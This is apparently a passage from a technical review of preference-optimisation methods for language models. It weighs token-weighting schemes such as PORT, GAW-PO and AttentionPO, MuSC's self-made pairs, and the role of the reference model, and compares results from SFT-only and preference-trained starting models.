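TI-DPO also uses gradients, but to measure how strongly the model's output depends on each token. It combines the result with a bell-shaped weighting by position. The measure doesn't show whether a penalty on the token would help or harm the chosen response. TI-DPO scored 40.91 in the *GAW-PO* comparison, about the same as DPO. In Huang, Li and colleagues' experiment, it left the SFT-only model almost unchanged, even though they tried several values of $\beta$ and the learning rate. A model that hardly changes after 61,000 pairs has probably not trained properly, so that result shows little about the weights.

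### Batch statistics for noisy labels

Token weights might also protect a model from incorrect labels. This would be useful for MuSC's pairs, since the rejected response sometimes meets a dropped constraint that the chosen one doesn't. *PORT* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) starts from a theoretical result that, to limit the damage from labels that are sometimes reversed, a token's weight should fall as the chance of a wrong label rises and as the token's gradient grows. Both quantities are hard to obtain during training, so *PORT* uses a rank-based substitute.

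PORT ranks the probabilities of all the tokens in a batch of pairs. Let $F_t^{w}$ and $F_t^{l}$ be the ranks, from 0 to 1, of the tokens at position $t$ in the chosen and rejected responses. Both tokens get the weight

$$c_t=\gamma\,e^{-\rho\,(F_t^{l}-F_t^{w})},$$

with $\gamma=1.5$ and $\rho=0.3$. If the rejected token is at the 90th percentile and the chosen one at the 40th, the weight is 1.29. With the ranks exchanged, it is 1.74. The model has to calculate these probabilities for DPO anyway, so the additional cost is negligible.

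The substitute is rough. Across 8,752 tokens, its correlation with the quantity it approximates was 0.45, so it accounts for about a fifth of the variation. It also compares tokens by position, so after the two notices diverge, it may compare unrelated words.

The researchers started from LLaMA2-7B and Qwen3-4B models that they describe as both "instruction-tuned" and "SFT", so it isn't clear whether either had already had preference training. On AlpacaFarm, a dataset for testing instruction following, they reversed 30% of the labels and had GPT-4 compare each trained model with its starting model. The LLaMA model won 67.6% of comparisons after PORT and 56.8% after DPO. The Qwen model won 53.6% after PORT and 46.3% after DPO, so DPO on noisy labels made it worse.

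They also trained models on the harmlessness part of HH, which has about 42,500 pairs, and tested them on 100 prompts. With 30% of the labels reversed, a classifier rated 55% of PORT's answers safe, compared with 42% of DPO's. With 40% reversed, the figures were 53% and 38%.

These safety results need caution. GPT-4's win rates should be partly independent of the classifier's ratings, but they follow them so closely that the two can't count as separate evidence. Three different runs with a safety rate of 0.48 all have a win rate of 61.8%, and two with a rate of 0.45 both have 59.3%. A model can also score well without being useful. In one printed example, the PORT model rambles about Mother's Day when asked how to push someone into a river, and the classifier counts the answer as harmless.

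Even if PORT helps with wrong labels, it may help less in a short run. When labels are reversed at random, Zhu, Wei and colleagues can guarantee a benefit only after the model has learned to separate most correctly labelled pairs. They note that lowering a pair's weight near the start of training removes more good signal than noise. Much of a run of about 62 updates, like MuSC's, might fall in that early phase.

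### Token choice or training strength

A weighting method can raise scores without finding the tokens that matter, if its weights also make training stronger, weaker or more like SFT. PORT's weights show how easily this can happen. With $\gamma=1.5$ and $\rho=0.3$, no weight can be lower than 1.11, so every token counts more than in DPO with the same $\beta$. In a small grid search, the researchers measured the margin between the log-probabilities of correctly labelled chosen and rejected responses:

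| ρ | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1.0 | γ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.080 | 0.232 | 0.293 |
| 0.3 | 0.092 | 0.262 | 0.309 |
| 0.5 | 0.080 | 0.245 | 0.265 |

Changing $\gamma$, which scales all the weights equally, made much more difference than changing $\rho$, which controls how much the weights vary between tokens. The grid has no run with $\rho=0$, where all tokens would have the same weight. Since the main comparisons fix DPO's $\beta$ at 0.1, some of PORT's advantage may come from scale alone.

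Of the papers on TGDPO, AttentionPO, GAW-PO and PORT, only *GAW-PO* reports controls with uniform and random weights. However, its learning rate was five times that of the DPO baseline, which may explain much of its headline gain of 0.97 points. When both methods used the higher learning rate, they performed similarly at large values of $\beta$, including the 0.1 used in the headline comparison.

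The methods differ when $\beta$ is small. DPO did best at about 0.02 and collapsed at lower values, while GAW-PO kept improving down to 0.002, the lowest value tested. Its average at that value was 47.82, higher than DPO's at any $\beta$.

The controls used this lowest setting. Weighting every rejected token equally, with no token selection, gave an average of 45.73, 4.7 points above the DPO baseline in the main comparison.

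More than half of the further gain from gradient-based weights comes from HumanEval+. On the other ten benchmarks, their average advantage over uniform weights is 1.0 point. The HumanEval+ score was also erratic. It was 75.4 with the standard method, 63.0 when two directions replaced the dataset-wide one, and 75.6 when four did. A change that large may depend on something narrow, such as how the model formats its code. Still, gradient-based weights beat uniform ones by 2 to 3 points on BBH and the coding tests LiveCodeBench and MBPP+, well beyond the variation between runs. Choosing tokens seems to help, but the strength of training matters more.

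A similar control for MuSC would need two constants, one matching its average weight on chosen responses and the other its average on rejected responses. If these averages differ, they change the balance between imitation and avoidance, and a single constant would not reproduce that change.

### The missing test with a few thousand pairs

To show what token weights contribute to data-efficient training of SFT-only models, an experiment would have to start from such a model, train it on a few thousand preference pairs, and compare the results with and without the weights. None of the token-weighting experiments discussed here does all three.

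| Experiment | SFT-only start | Pairs | Compared with unweighted training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSC, UltraChat and Tulu models | Yes | About 2,000 | No |
| MuSC, tests of the weights | No | About 2,000 | Yes |
| TGDPO, SFT-Mixture model | Yes | About 61,000 | Yes |
| AttentionPO and OTPO, UltraChat model | Yes | 61,135 | Yes |
| GAW-PO and TIS-DPO, Olmo 3 | Yes | About 209,000 | Yes |
| PORT, safety test | Unclear | About 42,500 | Yes |

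Results from the larger datasets may not hold with only 2,000 pairs, where token weights could be more valuable but also less reliable. TGDPO's weights would come from a DPO model trained on only those pairs, and that model might not yet distinguish important tokens from the rest. AttentionPO avoids this problem because its weights come from the starting model. GAW-PO depends on the dataset mainly through its average direction, which would be noisier with fewer pairs. But in the Olmo 3 experiments, the direction from the token's own pair determined the score for 79% of rejected tokens.

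Computing the weights would take little time. At the rate reported for Olmo 3, GAW-PO's weights for 2,000 pairs would take about 0.6 GPU-hours, and AttentionPO would need 4,000 forward passes. Measuring the effect of the weights would be harder, because it may be no larger than the margin of error on AlpacaEval 2. Each version would need several training runs and a test such as IFEval to show whether the weights improve compliance with instructions or only the general quality of the answers.

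## What changes when the model has already had preference training

Huang and colleagues tested MuSC mainly on preference-trained models, and added the UltraChat and Tulu models to exclude the influence of that training. Earlier preference training may have already taught the model what it would learn from the new pairs, or left less room for improvement, and either would make a good method look weak. It could also inflate a method's results if the model has already learned to write answers that make useful pairs.

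Models tend to learn similar things from different preference datasets. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) trained an SFT-only model, Tulu 2 13B, with DPO on 14 datasets. The best dataset raised the model's average score for instruction following from 44.2 to 52.8 and for truthfulness from 56.6 to 69.3. The score for factual knowledge stayed within a point of its starting level on all 14. A model that has already trained on one preference dataset has probably learned part of what it could learn from a second.

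### MuSC from both starts

Huang and colleagues used 2,000 WizardLM instructions for all four models, and each model generated its own preference pairs. The table gives MuSC's gains in points.

| Starting model | ComplexBench | FollowBench, all met | CFBench, constraints met | CFBench, all met | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraChat, SFT-only | +11.35 | +15.29 | +12 | +7 | +5.19 |
| Tulu, SFT-only | +8.46 | +15.00 | +14 | +8 | +7.20 |
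| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | +3.24 | +4.51 | +5 | +6 | +2.67 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | +2.76 | +2.92 | +5 | +8 | +4.76 |

MuSC improved the SFT-only models' ComplexBench scores by about three times as much as the preference-trained models' scores. The SFT-only models started with lower scores, but this doesn't fully explain the difference, because MuSC removed about 20% of their failures and only 8% of the preference-trained models' failures.

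On CFBench's instruction rate, however, both kinds of model gained about the same. Each additional point of per-constraint accuracy raises this rate more when a model is already fairly reliable. With five independent constraints, improving per-constraint accuracy from 54% to 66% would raise the instruction rate by 8 points, and improving it from 74% to 79% would raise the rate by 9. A user who needs every constraint met might therefore benefit as much from training the stronger model as from training the weaker one.

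Results for SFT-only and preference-trained models differ more when the training data has no built-in contrast between better and worse answers. I-SHEEP, which trains a model on its own better answers, raised the FollowBench scores of the SFT-only models by 8.6 and 6.9 points. With the same source of instructions, it raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score by only 1.2 points and lowered Qwen2's by 4.3. A preference-trained model seems already able to do much of what an SFT-only model learns by imitating its own better answers.

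Self-Reward, where the model judges its own answers, ran into a similar difficulty with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Its best version scored 64.30 on ComplexBench, close to MuSC's 64.73, but left the AlpacaEval 2 win rate unchanged. Using GPT-4 as the judge gave 63.52 on ComplexBench and lowered the win rate by 3 points. Since GPT-4 did not improve the results, poor judgement was probably not the main problem, which supports Huang and colleagues' view that answers to the same instruction are too alike.

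After MuSC, the Tulu model scored higher than the untreated Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ComplexBench (62.98 against 61.49) and met more of CFBench's constraints (70% against 64%), though the ComplexBench lead is small enough to be chance. It remained well behind on FollowBench (51.26 against 62.39) and AlpacaEval 2 (13.20 against 21.07). Both models come from the same pretrained Llama 3, but Meta used different SFT data as well as preference training, so the remaining gap can't be attributed to preference training alone.

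### Whose answers the pairs contain

Deng and colleagues trained an SFT-only Llama 3 model and a Llama 3 Instruct model on the same preference pairs with the same settings. They used two datasets, UltraFeedback and a variant of it with answers generated by Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The table shows gains in length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, where the SFT-only model started at 9.61 and the Instruct model at 22.92.

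| Training pairs | UltraFeedback, SFT-only | UltraFeedback, Instruct | Instruct's answers, SFT-only | Instruct's answers, Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 at random | +2.72 | −0.18 | +1.97 | +8.59 |
| 6,000 selected by BeeS | +9.92 | +7.11 | +12.06 | +13.44 |
| Full dataset | +7.71 | +5.72 | +10.31 | +9.39 |

On UltraFeedback, which contains other models' answers, the SFT-only model gained more than the Instruct model from every set of pairs. On the other dataset, which contains the Instruct model's own answers, the Instruct model gained more from both small sets. The most striking difference was with random pairs, where 6,000 from UltraFeedback did not improve the Instruct model's win rate but 6,000 of its own raised it by 8.6 points. The datasets also differ in who judged the answers and how the pairs were chosen, so who wrote the answers may not fully explain these results.

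In a further test of BeeS, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct also improved substantially despite its high starting score, rising from 31.27 to 46.20 with 6,000 selected pairs.

Deng and colleagues' results from repeated rounds of DPO suggest that the Instruct model's limited room to improve starts to matter after the first round. It gained 17.6 points in the first round but only 2.0 in each of the next two, while the SFT-only model gained 8.0, 5.4 and 6.0. Their total gains were similar, at 21.6 and 19.4 points.

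AttentionPO, which weights tokens by the model's attention, gives a less controlled comparison. Huang, Li and colleagues trained the SFT-only model on about 61,000 UltraFeedback pairs and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 60,000 pairs of its own answers. These are the gains from a single evaluation of each model:

| Start and training | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
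| SFT-only, DPO | +13.68 | +28.62 | +1.07 |
| SFT-only, AttentionPO | +12.35 | +39.80 | +1.05 |
| Instruct, DPO | +15.42 | +16.41 | −0.05 |
| Instruct, AttentionPO | +27.17 | +14.49 | +0.41 |

With AttentionPO, the SFT-only model gained more on Arena-Hard and MT-Bench, and the Instruct model gained more on AlpacaEval 2. AttentionPO beat plain DPO by 11.8 points on AlpacaEval 2 with the Instruct model and by 11.2 points on Arena-Hard with the SFT-only model, but did slightly worse than DPO on the other of these two tests in each case. These differences are a reason for caution about using MuSC's token weights on SFT-only models, because Huang and colleagues measured the weights' benefit only on preference-trained models.

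### Separating room from fit

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, tested more directly whether the starting score or the source of the answers matters. They trained each model with DPO on either UltraFeedback's answers or its own answers to the same prompts. The same preference model, PairRM, labelled both sets. Their Zephyr model is Mistral 7B after SFT on UltraChat.

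| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2 before | Gain, UltraFeedback's answers | Gain, own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.59 | +3.14 | +9.45 |
| Zephyr, SFT-only | 8.12 | +12.65 | +5.58 |
| Zephyr after DPO on UltraFeedback | 20.77 | +3.00 | +12.51 |
| Phi-2 | 5.81 | +0.16 | −1.60 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, SFT-only | 5.41 | +1.83 | −0.56 |
| Pythia-6.9B, SFT-only | 1.81 | −0.53 | −0.79 |

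The two Zephyr rows are the best evidence that preference training itself changes which pairs are useful. After one round on UltraFeedback, Zephyr responded much as Llama-3-8B-Instruct did, gaining little from further training on UltraFeedback's answers and a lot from training on its own. It had already learned most of what it could from UltraFeedback, but it still had room to improve.

The order of training also mattered. Training on UltraFeedback's answers first and then on Zephyr's own gave a final win rate of 33.28%, while the reverse order gave 22.22%.

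A low starting score does not guarantee a large gain. The models in the last three rows had the most room to improve but improved least, perhaps because they were too weak to produce or learn the better answers. Length may also have inflated the SFT-only Zephyr's gain on UltraFeedback, as its average answer grew from 824 to 1,903 characters.

Sun and colleagues propose that a model first needs varied answers to learn what the preferences are, and later needs high-quality answers to refine its behaviour. To check this, they also trained Zephyr on answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which were better than UltraFeedback's but less varied. The Llama answers raised the SFT-only model's win rate by 5.4 points, less than half the gain from UltraFeedback's answers. When the model had already been trained for a round on UltraFeedback, the Llama answers raised its win rate by 8.6 points, while UltraFeedback's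 raised it by 3.0. So how well preference pairs suit a model depends only partly on how close they are to its own writing.

They also offer a test for choosing the data before training:

1. Take two of the model's own answers and two from the dataset for each prompt.
2. Compare each of the model's answers with each of the dataset's, using the preference model as the judge.
3. Train on the model's own answers if they win more than half of all the comparisons, and on the dataset's answers otherwise.

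Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers won 62% of comparisons, while those of the SFT-only Zephyr won 40%. DPO on UltraFeedback raised Zephyr's win rate to 66%. The rule identified the better source of answers in most cases but failed for Zephyr after a round of training on its own answers. Following it would have meant another such round, adding 5.5 points, when training on UltraFeedback's answers would have added 8.5.

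By this test, an SFT-only model like Zephyr should train on other models' answers first, but MuSC trains it on its own. The advice may not apply to MuSC, because PairRM judges general quality, while MuSC creates contrast by removing constraints from the instruction. Pan and colleagues consider it an open question when a model's own answers help, and warn that relying on them too heavily can make training unstable. A useful experiment would apply MuSC to the SFT-only Zephyr before and after a round of preference training on UltraFeedback.

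### A weak reference model

A third possible explanation is the reference model. DPO normally penalises a model for moving away from a copy of its starting point, so an SFT-only model is held close to a weak reference and a preference-trained model to a better one. Liu and colleagues tested this by starting from an SFT-only model and changing only the reference. The table shows the best AlpacaEval 2 score over several values of $\beta$.

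| Reference model | Reference's own score | Mistral 7B SFT, trained | Tulu 2 7B, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the starting model | 7.57 or 8.50 | 16.25 | 10.46 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 20.55 | 20.25 | 7.85 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 34.40 | 15.37 | 11.17 |

They conclude that a stronger reference helps only if it is compatible with the model being trained. Mistral did best with a reference built from the same pretrained model, and did slightly worse with the much stronger Llama-3-70B than with an ordinary reference. For Tulu, which comes from Llama 2, the Mistral reference removed all the benefit of DPO and caused degenerate text at low values of $\beta$. The evidence that Llama-3-70B helped Tulu is weak, since the gain over an ordinary reference was only 0.7 points.

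Removing the reference did not solve the problem. When Liu and colleagues used the model's log-probability alone as the reward, Mistral scored 12.84 and its answers averaged 745 tokens, twice as long as with DPO. Even a weak reference helped keep training stable.

The best $\beta$ with a suitable stronger reference was 1.0, compared with 0.01 or 0.02 for a copy of the start. Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-DPO*, give an analysis that helps explain this. Let $g$ be a model's log-probability for the chosen response minus that for the rejected one. The gradient factor for a pair is then

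$$\sigma\big(\beta(g_{\text{ref}}-g_\theta)\big).$$

When the reference is a copy of the starting model, this factor is 0.5 for every pair at first. A different reference can act as a gradual form of data selection. Suppose the starting model has $g_\theta=0$ for two pairs, while the reference has $g_{\text{ref}}=3$ for one and $-3$ for the other. At $\beta=1$, the factors are 0.95 and 0.05, so training mostly uses the pair that the reference ranks correctly. At $\beta=0.01$, both factors are close to 0.5, so the choice of reference hardly affects the weighting.

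Pre-DPO obtains such a reference without an outside model. It trains the starting model with DPO, uses the result as the reference, and then trains the starting model afresh on the same pairs. Compared with plain DPO, this raised the length-controlled win rate by 2.0 and 2.6 points for two SFT-only models, and by 3.0 and 1.1 points for two preference-trained ones. A second pass of ordinary DPO did worse than Pre-DPO in the two cases tested, so extra training doesn't explain the gain. Liu and colleagues had earlier tried a DPO-trained reference on Mistral and improved on it only from 16.24 to 16.75.

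These gains are small and similar for both kinds of start. If a weak reference were the main limit on SFT-only models, those models should have gained clearly more than the preference-trained ones. Results for SimPO, which has no reference model, are mixed. In Pan, Shen and colleagues' experiments, SimPO beat DPO by 2.6 and 9.9 points from SFT-only starts and lost by 2.5 and 0.5 points from preference-trained ones. This pattern would be expected if a weak reference were limiting the SFT-only models, but Pan, Shen and colleagues suggest that differences in answer length between the datasets could be responsible. In the AttentionPO experiments, however, SimPO beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2 from both starts.

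Other researchers update the reference model during training. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes one comparison in which an updated reference model did better than a fixed one.

### Preferences inherited through SFT

An SFT-only model can still learn preferences indirectly. ChatGPT, a preference-trained chatbot, wrote the conversations in UltraChat, so a model that imitates them also picks up the effects of ChatGPT's preference training. In the ideal case used to derive DPO, the chatbot is an older model $\pi_0$ with its probabilities reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$. With enough examples, SFT reproduces the chatbot's probabilities, including the effect of the reward. For example, $\pi_0$ might write polite and curt water notices equally often. If politeness adds 0.2 to the reward and $\beta=0.1$, the chatbot writes the polite notice 88% of the time, and an SFT model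 that imitates it perfectly does the same without training on any comparisons.

Imitation is less complete in practice. In Blank and colleagues' experiment, SFT passed on the habit of giving way to users much more weakly than DPO did. MuSC's UltraChat model inherited some preferences but still started far below the preference-trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on every benchmark.

Before DPO, Liu and colleagues' UltraChat-trained Mistral gave the better response the higher probability in only 43.5% of UltraFeedback pairs, which is worse than chance. This may reflect response length rather than a lack of inheritance, because longer texts usually have lower probabilities, and in Huang, Li and colleagues' copy of the dataset the chosen responses averaged 269 tokens and the rejected ones 235. Comparing responses of equal length would be a fairer test.

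SFT on selected answers is another borderline case. Pan and colleagues used SFT to train a model on the best of five answers, as chosen by a reward model. The model is SFT-only by its loss function, which contained no comparison. But its win rate came close to DPO's, so it had already learned much of what preference pairs would teach about everyday requests.

A model trained without any chatbot-written data might gain more from 2,000 preference pairs, because more of their content would be new to it. It might also gain less from MuSC, if its own answers were too poor to make useful pairs. The MuSC, BeeS and AttentionPO experiments don't test either possibility, because the training data for their SFT-only models included chatbot-written answers.

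Two older experiments come closer. Rafailov and colleagues used DPO to improve a summarisation model after SFT on Reddit users' summaries. Feng and Yang's GPT-2, trained on Shakespeare's sonnets, gained little from DPO. Neither model was trained on chatbot-written answers, but the tasks were narrow, and the summarisation experiment used tens of thousands of preference pairs.

A direct test would fine-tune two copies of one pretrained model, one on human-written answers and the other on chatbot-written answers to the same prompts, with similar lengths and accuracy. Both copies would then train on the same 2,000 preference pairs. A larger gain for the copy trained on human-written answers would suggest that the chatbot-written answers had already taught the other copy some of what the pairs teach. Repeating the test with MuSC's self-made pairs would show whether chatbot-written answers also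 help a model produce better training data. The pretraining data would need to be free of chatbot text too. Pythia's predates ChatGPT, but Pythia-6.9B got slightly worse after one round of DPO in Sun and colleagues' experiments, so the test would need a stronger model whose pretraining data is similarly free of chatbot text.
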